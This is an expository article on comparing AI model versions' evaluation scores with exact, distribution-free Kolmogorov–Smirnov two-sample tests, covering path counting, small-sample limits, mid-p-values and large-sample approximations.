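# Comparing AI Evaluation Scores Between Model Versions with Distribution-Free Two-Sample Tests and Exact P-Values

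## Scores, samples and hypothesis tests

When developers update an AI model, they usually run the same evaluations on the new version as on the old one and compare the scores. The scores rarely match exactly, even if the update changed nothing of substance, because each score depends partly on chance. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would readily produce. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares the whole distribution of scores, not only their averages, and requires no assumption about its shape. As Hodges recounted in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, Smirnov proposed it in 1939 by analogy with Kolmogorov's 1933 test for comparing a single sample with a fully specified distribution. For small samples, a computer can find the test's exact p-value by counting.

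AI researchers have mostly compared evaluation scores without statistical tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites the same figure and adds that researchers who do use statistics often choose unsuitable methods. Testing matters most when gaps are small. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library of that name, a 2-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise expected from the sample size alone. The paper also reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after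 correction for the number of comparisons.

Exact p-values are attractive because they don't require a large sample or normally distributed scores. They are exact only under certain assumptions about how the scores arose, which benchmark scores may or may not meet.

### What an evaluation produces

A benchmark is a list of items, each a question or task. A run is one pass of a model version over the list, and it gives one score per item. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, takes these results as a table with one row for each item, model and score, and an extra column for the run if the evaluator went through the items more than once.

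A pass/fail score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rubric grade takes one of a few values, such as 0, 1 or 2, according to written criteria. A continuous metric can take any value in a range, such as the degree to which a translation overlaps with a reference text. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, 20.9% on softer matching with partial credit, 17.1% on a language model acting as judge, and 13.0% on human raters. Most benchmark scores therefore take very few distinct values, so many are tied, but the classical theory of the KS test assumes that no two scores are equal.

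Evaluators usually boil the scores down to a mean. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, grades answers from 0 to 2 and reports the mean as a percentage of the maximum, so that 50% corresponds to a mean grade of 1. Very different performances can produce that 50%. Take two invented model versions, each with ten answers graded on such a scale:

| Grade | Version A: answers | Version B: answers | Version A: share at or below | Version B: share at or below |
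|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both versions have a mean score of exactly 1, but version A gives mediocre answers nearly everywhere, while version B either gets full marks or fails outright. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers. The two versions have different score distributions, meaning that the possible grades occur with different frequencies.

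The last two columns are the values of the empirical distribution function. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$F_n(t) = \frac{\text{number of scores } x_i \text{ with } x_i \le t}{n},$$

the share of observed scores that are at most $t$. The KS statistic, $D$, is the largest vertical gap between two such functions, here 0.3. With only ten scores a side, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Pass/fail marks leave no room for this kind of difference: a pass rate of 70% already implies 70% ones and 30% zeros, so two versions with the same mean have the same distribution.

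Some AI researchers already compare whole distributions. *PhAIL* (2026), a robotics benchmark, uses the two-sample KS statistic as its primary test for ranking models, computing it for each object in the test and then averaging. *FoodSense* (2026), which studies models that predict taste, smell, texture and sound from food photographs, uses the test to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Their ratings differed significantly at the 5% level ($D = 0.134$). The ratings from a version with simpler, single-stage training did not differ significantly from the base model's ($D = 0.036$).

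### What a test can and cannot promise

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here the claim that the two versions have the same score distribution. The evaluator computes a statistic that tends to grow as the data depart from this claim, and compares it with its null distribution, the probabilities of its possible values when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed, given the null hypothesis *and every other assumption of the test*. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that last condition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if all the assumptions held, but it does not show which assumption, if any, is wrong. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and a p-value of 0.40 does not prove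 that the two versions perform alike.

The level of a test is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the evaluator fixes in advance. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the level. The size is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A test is conservative if its size is below its level and anti-conservative if its size is above it. Power is how often the test detects a difference that exists.

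Suppose, for example, that each version has three scores, that all six scores are different, and that the new version's three are the highest. If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are independent, each of the 20 possible sets of three scores was equally likely to belong to the new version. In two of those sets, the new version's scores are either all above or all below the old version's, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, so at the 5% level it never rejects the null hypothesis, and its size and power are both zero.

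The p-value of 0.10 is nonetheless exact, because it comes from the true null distribution for three scores against three rather than from an approximation that is accurate only in large samples. Exactness guarantees that the test's size does not exceed its level. The calculation was also distribution-free, because the number 20 would have been the same for bell-shaped or lopsided scores. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Non-parametric test* uses the term for tests whose inferences do not depend on the particular probability distribution under the null hypothesis. Hodges notes that the KS test has this property for all continuous distributions, those in which equal scores have probability zero.

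Nonparametric and distribution-free tests still make assumptions about how the data were collected. MathWorld's *Nonparametric Test* notes that "Nonparametric does not mean assumption-free," and Greenland and colleagues point out that such methods depend on random sampling or randomization, conditions that are easy to state but hard to satisfy. For the two-sample KS test, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Smirnov test* requires all observations, within and across the two samples, to be mutually independent, and those within each sample to share one continuous distribution. The scores in each sample are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution.

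Suppose a spreadsheet error duplicates every row in the example of three scores against three. The evaluator now has six scores per version. There are 924 ways to pick six scores from twelve, and still only two of them separate the versions completely. The counting is as exact as before, but the duplicate rows lower the p-value from 0.10 to 0.002 without adding any evidence.

Real benchmarks contain milder forms of the same duplication, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into many languages (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error of the mean score (the typical size of its chance variation) was about three times larger once the calculation accounted for such groups. *PhAIL* guards against a similar problem by computing its p-values from resampled whole episodes of robot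 activity instead of the classical null distribution of $D$.

### Fixed items or a wider population

Whether scores can count as i.i.d. depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items that resemble them. The same distinction applies to whole score distributions.

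*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) adopts the fixed-items view, describing it as natural for benchmarking and auditing, where the evaluation set often exists in advance and is the entire population of interest. The only randomness is then in the model's answers and their grading. A version might have a 95% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. Its scores on those two items can be independent, but they are not identically distributed, so they are not i.i.d.

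Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) sets up evaluation in much the same way, treating item-level results as i.i.d. draws. Under this assumption, each score comes from picking an item at random and then answering it, so all the scores have the same distribution before the items are known. This is a strong assumption that few benchmarks justify, and for most it is hard to say what population the items were randomly sampled from. Bean and colleagues found random sampling of items in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and it was the sole method in only 7.0%. Another 12.3% used whatever datasets were readily accessible.

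*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and both would give the same answers every time. B is better by two on those 100 questions, and no test is needed to show it. But if the questions were drawn at random, the number that a model like A gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is not reliable evidence that B is better in general. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work by Keller and colleagues, likewise notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

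Wang accepts the fixed-items target only for special cases, such as a driving test with public questions or a list of important open problems. That seems too strict for model updates, since a company may reasonably want to know whether a new version does worse on a particular set of tasks its product must handle. A claim that the new version reasons better needs the wider target. Under that target, however, the two samples may not be independent, because both versions normally answer the same items and tend to score low on any hard item that is drawn. With fixed items, each item's difficulty is a constant, so sharing the items doesn't create this dependence.

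### Where the chance comes from

The scores in an evaluation vary with the choice of items, with the sampling of the model's outputs and with the grading. Miller separates the item from the answer by writing the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that item and $\epsilon_i$ is a random part that averages zero. With $n$ independently drawn items and one answer to each, the variance of the mean score is

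$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon_i$. Suppose that the marks are pass/fail and that the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Then $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6, so the randomness of the answers contributes twice as much as the choice of items. Actual benchmarks can look quite different. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to differences between items.

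Answers vary because a language model ordinarily generates text by drawing each fragment in turn at random from a probability distribution. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) puts the share of variance within a single model at 10–34% for such tasks. Evaluators can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable fragment. Repeated runs may still disagree. Messing cites a finding that the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the model at that temperature is the object of study. In one of Miller's examples, doing so rounds each item's chance of success to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between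 items from 1/12 to 1/4.

A language-model judge can add a lot of randomness to scores, whereas grading against an answer key adds little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in a set of judge scores was noise between repeated gradings of the same question. Judges also differ from one another. In Messing's analysis of 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges over particular items for 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026), at its default settings on a conversation benchmark, attributes more than 94% of benchmark variance to how lenient or severe each judge is overall.

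A judge's leniency shifts every score in a run at once, so adding items does not average it away as it does the noise in individual answers. In Messing's simulations, conventional confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew. If an evaluator switches judges between the old version and the new one, a two-sample test may well return a tiny p-value, which may reflect the change of judge rather than a difference between the versions.

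The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one observation. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) compares two models by running each repeatedly on the same 164 programming problems, taking the success rate of a whole run as one observation and treating the runs as independent. This is a defensible choice for measuring performance on those 164 problems, since each run is a fresh set of answers, but no number of runs would support a conclusion about other programming problems. Pooling the individual marks from all the runs would give a far larger sample, but not an i.i.d. one. Marks on easy and hard problems have different distributions if the problems are treated as fixed, and, as Miller points out, repeated answers to one problem are not independent if the problems are drawn from a wider population. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state which assumptions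 about independence and distribution their inferences rest on, how they checked them, and how a violation would change the interpretation.

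## The exact null distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Suppose an old model version has $m$ scores and a new version has $n$, and let $F_m$ and $G_n$ be their empirical distribution functions. The KS statistic $D$ is the larger of two one-sided statistics:

$$D^+ = \max_t\,[F_m(t) - G_n(t)], \qquad D^- = \max_t\,[G_n(t) - F_m(t)], \qquad D = \max(D^+, D^-).$$

A large $D^+$ means that many more of the old version's scores than the new version's lie at or below some point on the scale, which suggests an improvement. A large $D^-$ suggests a decline. Both can be large at once. If version A in the earlier ten-answer example is the old version and version B is the new one, $D^+$ and $D^-$ both equal 0.3, because B has more zeros and more twos than A.

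Hodges considered the one-sided form appropriate for asking whether a new method gives larger values than the standard one at some quantile, such as the median. The evaluator has to choose the direction before looking at the scores, because picking the larger of $D^+$ and $D^-$ afterwards is the same as using $D$, which has a larger p-value.

### Only the order of the scores matters

In an invented example, the old version has six scores (0.12, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.83, 0.90) and the new one has four (0.25, 0.38, 0.60, 0.71). Sorting all ten from lowest to highest and writing x for each old score and y for each new one gives xyxyxxyyxx, the ordering that Hodges used as a worked example in 1957.

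These ten letters are enough to compute $D$. The old version's empirical distribution function rises by 1/6 at each x, and the new version's rises by 1/4 at each y. After $i$ old scores and $j$ new ones, the functions differ by $i/6 - j/4$, no matter how far apart the scores are. Taking the logarithm of every score would therefore leave the order of the letters and $D$ unchanged.

If the null hypothesis is true, every ordering is equally likely. Hodges argues that when all ten scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, drawing six for the old version and four for the new is equivalent to drawing ten scores and then picking six of them at random for the old version. There are $\binom{10}{6} = 210$ ways to pick, so each ordering has probability 1/210. For sample sizes $m$ and $n$, the probability is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The shape of the score distribution affects the values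 of the ten scores, but not which version each score belongs to.

MIT's lecture notes *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015) give another argument for the same conclusion. One can generate scores from any continuous distribution by drawing uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and applying the inverse of the distribution function. The conversion preserves their order and leaves $D$ unchanged, so the null distribution of $D$ must be the one for uniform numbers. If the distribution has jumps, as with rubric grades, the conversion turns many different numbers into the same score. The argument then fails, and ties need a different count.

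The argument needs the i.i.d. assumption only to make the 210 assignments equally likely. It also holds for exchangeable scores, whose joint probability stays the same after any reassignment of the version labels. But if the new version were given easier items, orderings with the y's near the top would be more likely than the rest, and a calculation that weights all 210 equally would be wrong.

### Counting paths

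Hodges drew each ordering as a path on graph paper. The path starts at (0, 0) and reads the letters from the lowest score to the highest, moving one unit right for each x and one unit up for each y. With six old scores and four new ones, it ends at (6, 4). At the point $(i, j)$, the gap between the two empirical distribution functions is $i/6 - j/4$. This gap is zero on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (6, 4), and its size is proportional to the distance from the diagonal. $D$ is therefore the size of the gap where the path is farthest from the diagonal.

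For xyxyxxyyxx the successive gaps, in twelfths, are 2, −1, 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, −4, −2 and 0. The largest positive gap is 2/12, so $D^+ = 1/6$. The most negative gap is −4/12, at the point (4, 4), where the path has passed all four new scores but only four of the six old ones, so $D^- = 1/3$ and $D = 1/3$.

The p-value is the share of the 210 paths that get at least this far from the diagonal. Hodges's "inside method" counts the paths that do not. Draw two boundaries parallel to the diagonal, one on each side, where the gap is exactly $d$, the observed value of $D$. Let $A(i,j)$ be the number of ways to reach $(i,j)$ while staying strictly between them. Any path to $(i,j)$ arrives either from the left or from below, so the counts add:

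$$A(i,j) = A(i-1,j) + A(i,j-1).$$

Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values …*, completes the rule with two conditions. The count is 0 at every point on or beyond a boundary. It is 1 at every point between the boundaries on the left or bottom edge of the grid, since the only path to such a point is a straight line.

In the example $d = 1/3$, and the rule gives the following counts, with a dash at every point on or beyond a boundary:

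| | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 | i = 5 | i = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **j = 4** | – | – | – | – | – | 8 | 16 |
| **j = 3** | – | – | – | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **j = 2** | – | – | 2 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| **j = 1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| **j = 0** | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |

Only 16 of the 210 paths stay inside, so the exact p-value is

$$P(D \ge 1/3) = 1 - \frac{16}{210} = \frac{194}{210} = \frac{97}{105} \approx 0.92.$$

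With samples this small, a gap of one third is no evidence of a change at all.

Hodges also pointed out that the additions can stop halfway. The grid looks the same after a half turn, so the number of inside paths through $(i,j)$ is $A(i,j)$ times $A(m-i,n-j)$. Here every inside path goes through (3, 2) at its fifth step. There are 4 ways to reach that point and 4 ways to finish from it, which again gives 16 inside paths.

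For a given p-value, the number of additions grows roughly as $n^{3/2}$, because the path length grows in proportion to $n$ while the corridor between the boundaries widens only as $\sqrt{n}$. The path counts grow exponentially, which eventually causes rounding errors on a computer. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values …*, still compute the p-value as one minus the share of paths that stay inside the corridor. They also allow boundaries of other shapes, for versions of $D$ that give gaps more weight in some parts of the scale.

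### The outside method

A one-sided test has only one boundary, so the region inside it is much larger and the number of additions grows as $n^2$. Hodges usually preferred to count the paths that reach the boundary, using a method he credited to Korolyuk. This method classifies each path by the first point where it reaches or passes the boundary.

An upward step reduces $i/6 - j/4$, so a path can reach the lower boundary, where this difference equals $1/3$, only on a step to the right. Each of the first three rows has one point where this can happen, namely (2, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 2). The fourth and fifth rows have none because the boundary there lies beyond the edge of the grid.

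| First point on or beyond the boundary | All paths to it | Paths that had not reached the boundary before | Ways to finish from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| (5, 2) | 21 | 7 | 3 | 21 |

We get the third column by subtraction. Five paths lead to (4, 1), but three of them go through (2, 0), which leaves two. Of the 21 paths to (5, 2), ten go through (2, 0), and another four first reach the boundary at (4, 1), which leaves seven. The products add up to 111, so $P(D^+ \ge 1/3) = 111/210$, or about 0.53.

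Rotating the grid by a half turn exchanges the two boundaries, so $P(D^- \ge 1/3)$ is also 111/210. This is the p-value for an evaluator who decided in advance to test only for a decline. An evaluator testing only for an improvement would use $D^+ = 1/6$, for which the same method gives a p-value of 173/210, or 0.82.

Doubling the one-sided count of 111 gives 222, which is more than the 210 paths in total. It exceeds the two-sided count of 194 because the 28 paths that reach both boundaries are counted twice. When the boundaries are too far apart for any path to reach both, the two-sided p-value is exactly twice the one-sided p-value.

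### Errors in the printed tables

Before computers were common, most users of the test looked up their p-values in printed tables. Massey (1951), *The Distribution of the Maximum Deviation Between two Sample Cumulative Step Functions*, described how to find the exact distribution for small samples and gave a short table for samples of equal size. Massey (1952), *Distribution Table for the Deviation Between two Sample Cumulatives*, gave a second table that included unequal sizes. Hodges checked about 125 of the values in the 1952 table and could not confirm 16 of them.

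In all 16 cases Massey's p-value was too large, exceeding Hodges's by between 2% and 34%. Most of the errors would not have changed a verdict at the usual significance levels, but one would have, because Massey printed 0.01100 where Hodges found 0.00946, which is below the 1% level. Three of the errors, all for samples of seven and eight, are the same size, 0.02984, or 192 paths out of 6,435, so a single slip in the additions probably spread to neighbouring entries. For $D = 1/2$ with those sample sizes, the inside method gives 5,196 inside paths and a p-value of $1239/6435 = 0.19254$. Hodges had the same value, while Massey had 0.22238.

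Tables of critical values still need checking. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) tabulates the smallest $D$ that leads to rejection at the 5% and 1% levels, with a star where no $D$ is large enough. The table has stars at both levels for five scores against five, but $D = 1$ has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.0079, which is below both.

A complete table would also be very long. If the sample sizes have no common factor, $D$ can take about $mn/2$ different values. Hodges calculated that a table would need 568 entries for all unequal pairs of sizes up to 10 and 8,707 for pairs up to 20, and judged that an adequate table would cost too much to publish.

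### A formula for equal samples

When both versions have $n$ scores, the grid is a square and the count has a closed form. The gap at $(i,j)$ is $(i-j)/n$, so for any whole number $a$ between 1 and $n$, $D^+ \ge a/n$ exactly when the path touches the line $i - j = a$.

To count the paths that do so, take the part of each path before it first touches the line and reflect it in the line. The starting point (0, 0) moves to $(a, -a)$, while the rest of the path still runs to $(n, n)$. Conversely, any path from $(a,-a)$ to $(n,n)$ must cross the line, because its two ends lie on opposite sides, and reflecting its first part back recovers exactly one of the original paths. The two sets of paths are therefore equally numerous. A path from $(a,-a)$ to $(n,n)$ has $2n$ steps, of which $n-a$ go right, so

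$$P(D^+ \ge a/n) = \binom{2n}{n-a} \bigg/ \binom{2n}{n}.$$

For the two-sided test, adding the paths that touch the upper line to those that touch the lower line counts some paths twice. Subtracting the paths that touch one line and later the other (in either order) removes too many, since a path that touches the lower line, the upper line and then the lower line again contains both patterns. So one adds back the paths with three alternating touches, subtracts those with four, and so on. After these corrections each path that touches either line counts exactly once. Each further touch requires one more reflection and moves the starting point further away, so the number of paths with $k$ alternating touches, starting with a given line, is $\binom{2n}{n-ka}$. The result is

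$$P(D \ge a/n) = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}\left[\binom{2n}{n-a} - \binom{2n}{n-2a} + \binom{2n}{n-3a} - \cdots\right],$$

where the sum stops once $ka$ exceeds $n$.

With ten untied scores per version, for example, $D = 0.3$ has the p-value $2(77{,}520 - 4{,}845 + 20)/184{,}756 = 0.79$. When $D$ is above one half, only the first term remains, because no path can reach both lines. As Wei and Dudley (2011) point out in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, the first term alone overstates the p-value in every other case, so it gives a quick upper bound.

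Gnedenko and Korolyuk published the formula in 1951. Drion (1952), in *Some Distribution-Free Tests for the Difference Between two Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions*, derived the exact distribution for samples of equal size from André's solution of the ballot problem, which is to find the probability that the winner of an election leads throughout the count. Wei and Dudley trace the technique of repeated reflections to Bachelier, who applied it to a random walk in 1901.

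Drion also asked how often one empirical distribution function lies above the other everywhere except at the ends, where they meet. For two samples of equal size $n$, path counting gives a probability of $1/(2n-1)$ under the null hypothesis. With ten scores per version that is 1/19, or 5.3%, so this pattern alone would not be significant at the 5% level, even though one version appears better at every point on the scale.

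Few such formulas exist for samples of unequal size. Hodges listed a one-sided formula for cases where one sample size is a multiple of the other, and added another for sizes that differ by one. Two earlier papers had given two-sided formulas for multiples, but one formula was hard to compute and the other was wrong. The recursion, however, works for any sample sizes. *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) treats the reflection formula as a special case of recursions with one or two boundaries.

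### What small samples allow

The most extreme result is complete separation, where every score of one version lies above every score of the other and $D = 1$. Only two orderings have this property, so the smallest attainable p-value is $2/\binom{m+n}{m}$. This is 0.10 for three scores against three (as in the earlier example), 0.029 for four against four, and 0.0079 for five against five. Four is therefore the smallest equal sample size at which the test can reject at the 5% level. With only one score from the new version, rejecting at that level requires at least 39 from the old.

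These limits matter for AI evaluation because repeated runs are expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three to five runs per task as common practice for benchmarks with a random element. If an evaluator compares two versions on a single task with three runs each, no result can be significant at the 5% level, even if the scores have no ties. With four or five runs each, the result is significant only if every score from one version is higher than every score from the other.

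Testing many tasks raises the minimum number of runs needed. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 tasks separately and divides the 5% level by 100 to allow for the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value of at most 0.0005. With seven runs per version, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.0006, so the evaluator needs at least eight runs per version on every task.

Small samples also make the test conservative, because $D$ takes few values and its p-value jumps between them. With equal samples of $n$ there are only $n$ possible values of $D$: 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The following figures come from the equal-sample formula and assume no ties:

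| Scores per version | Smallest D that rejects at the 5% level | Its p-value, which is the size of the test | p-value of the next smaller D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0 (never rejects) | – |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.026 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

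With ten scores per version, $D = 0.6$ has a p-value of 0.052, and the next possible value, 0.7, has a p-value of 0.012. A test at the nominal 5% level therefore rejects a true null hypothesis only 1.2% of the time. Ten is a realistic sample size, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs for each agent it tested.

More data do not always help with this problem. Going from nine scores per version to ten lowers the size from 3.4% to 1.2% and raises the gap needed for rejection from 0.67 to 0.70. Even at 20 scores per version the size is only 3.4%.

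Slightly unequal sample sizes can bring the test's false-positive rate closer to a chosen level. With 20 scores in each sample, $D$ has 20 possible values, but with 19 in one and 20 in the other it has 191, because the two functions rise by steps of different heights. The MIT notes give $P(D \ge 0.4) = 0.0503$ for 19 against 20, so rejecting when $D \ge 0.4$ gives a false-positive rate of almost exactly 5%. An evaluator could plan for unequal samples in advance, but dropping a score after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

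### Randomised p-values and mid-p-values

With ten scores per version, a test at the 1.23% or 5.24% level has exactly that size, apart from rounding, and so is not conservative, because those levels are attainable p-values. *Test statistics and p-values* (Gurevich and Vovk, 2017) calls a p-value with this property "range-exact". The simplest way to avoid conservativeness is therefore to choose an attainable level before seeing the data, such as 5.24% rounded up to 5.3%, and to reject when $D$ is 0.6 or more. This only requires giving up the conventional 5% level, though readers may suspect that the evaluator chose the level after seeing the data.

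Randomisation can give a test a size of exactly 5%, but it leaves borderline results to chance. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) gives an example with five pass/fail trials, a null hypothesis that the chance of passing is one half, and a 10% level. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of five passes is 0.031 and the probability of four or more is 0.188, so neither cut-off gives 10%. A test that always rejects after five passes, and rejects with probability 0.44 after four, has a size of exactly 10%.

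The same method works for $D$. With ten scores per version, the evaluator always rejects when $D$ is at least 0.7 and rejects with probability 0.94 when $D$ is exactly 0.6, which brings the size to exactly 5%. The corresponding randomised p-value is

$$P(D > d) + U \cdot P(D = d),$$

where $d$ is the observed value and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For $d = 0.6$ it falls anywhere between 0.012 and 0.052.

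The drawback is that two evaluators with identical scores may reach opposite verdicts, and an unscrupulous one could keep drawing random numbers until a convenient p-value appeared. Stevens, an early proponent of the method, conceded in 1950 that "most people will find repugnant the idea of adding yet another random element". Habiger and Rudra mention a milder option, the fuzzy p-value, in which the evaluator reports the whole interval from 0.012 to 0.052 instead of drawing a random number, but this doesn't settle whether to reject the null hypothesis.

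The mid-p-value replaces $U$ with one half, which makes it the average of the ordinary p-value and the next smaller attainable one (*False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, 2011). According to Gurevich and Vovk, Lancaster introduced it partly because computing randomised p-values could be "time-consuming and even embarrassing to the statistician." With ten scores per version and $D = 0.6$, the mid-p-value is 0.032, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

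Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, note that a test based on the mid-p-value can exceed its stated error rate, but never by more than a factor of two. The error rate reaches this limit with three scores per version. Complete separation then has an ordinary p-value of 0.10 and a mid-p-value of exactly 0.05, so a mid-p test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The error rate falls to 7.9% with five scores per version and 5.2% with ten. With 20, the mid-p-value doesn't change which results are significant, because the result just short of significance, $D = 0.4$, has a mid-p-value of 0.057.

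Statisticians disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile. Agresti and Gottard, quoted in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, think it more sensible to use a method whose actual error rate is close to the nominal one than to insist on never exceeding it. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues observe that people often prefer the ordinary p-value in settings such as clinical trials, where the error rate must not exceed the level. For untied scores, an evaluator can decide case by case, because path counting gives the mid-p test's true size for any pair of sample sizes. With ten scores per version, a size of 5.2% instead of 1.2% looks worthwhile, but with three, a size of 10% is hard to defend.

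Gurevich and Vovk propose using a second statistic to rank the orderings that share the same value of the first. This remedy requires no randomness and keeps the test within its level. With ten scores per version, there are 184,756 orderings, and a 5% test may reject for at most 9,237 of them. Of these orderings, 2,280 have $D \ge 0.7$ and another 7,410 have $D = 0.6$, so the test can reject for all of the first group and 6,957 of the second. The evaluator could rank the second group by the difference between the two versions' average ranks and reject for all but the 453 or so orderings with the smallest difference. The size would then be very close to 5%, depending on how many orderings also share the same value of the second statistic. The evaluator must choose that statistic before seeing the scores, and the test's result no longer depends on $D$ alone.

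Conservatism is most harmful when an evaluator combines many small tests. Fisher's method, for instance, adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so a small upward bias in each one accumulates. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues applied it to network records from about 18,000 computers, four of which a security team had used to simulate an attack. One of those four ranked joint 8,118th for suspicion with ordinary p-values and second with mid-p-values. The researchers also proved that, when every null hypothesis is true, the average of $k$ independent mid-p-values falls below one half by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-6kt^2}$. If an evaluator compared two versions on 100 independent tasks and the mid-p-values averaged 0.4, the combined p-value would be at most 0.0025, even if no single task had enough runs to give a significant result.

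## Large-sample approximation, numerical stability and software

Path counting is practical by hand for about ten scores a side, but a benchmark may have thousands of items. For most of the test's history its users relied on an approximation instead. Smirnov proved that if both samples grow without limit, with the ratio of their sizes settling to a constant, the null distribution of $D$ approaches a fixed curve. This gives

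$$p \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-2k^2z^2}, \qquad z = D\sqrt{\frac{mn}{m+n}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{mn/(m+n)}$ adjusts for sample size, because a gap of 0.2 is weak evidence of a difference with ten scores per version and very strong evidence with a thousand.

For equal sample sizes, the series follows from the reflection formula. With $D = a/n$, the $k$-th term of that formula contains the ratio of $\binom{2n}{n-ka}$ to $\binom{2n}{n}$. For large $n$ this ratio is close to $e^{-k^2a^2/n}$. Since $a^2/n = 2z^2$, this equals $e^{-2k^2z^2}$, the exponential in the $k$-th term of the series.

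Only the first exponential matters when the p-value is small. Wei and Dudley calculated that when the first term equals 0.05, the whole series equals 0.04999922. The approximate cut-off at the 5% level is therefore $z = 1.358$. With 1,000 untied scores per version, $D$ must be at least 0.061 to reach it.

### How far off the limit is in small samples

If each version has five scores and every new score is above every old one, then $z = \sqrt{2.5}$. The large-sample approximation gives a p-value of $2e^{-5} = 0.0135$, which is 70% above the exact value of $2/252 = 0.0079$.

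In 2012, a user of SciPy, a scientific library for the programming language Python, noticed that it returned 0.0038 for this comparison, while the statistical language R returned 0.0079. The contributor who replied, josef.pktd (2012), in *ks_2samp is not giving the same results as ks.test in R*, found the cause in a small-sample correction. Writing $E$ for $\sqrt{mn/(m+n)}$, SciPy computed

$$z = D\left(E + 0.12 + \frac{0.11}{E}\right)$$

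and put the result into Smirnov's series. Stephens had published this correction for Kolmogorov's one-sample test, and josef.pktd had no reference for using it with two samples. For five against five, it raises the multiplier from 1.581 to 1.771 and lowers the p-value from 0.0135 to 0.0038. No arrangement of ten scores has an exact p-value that small.

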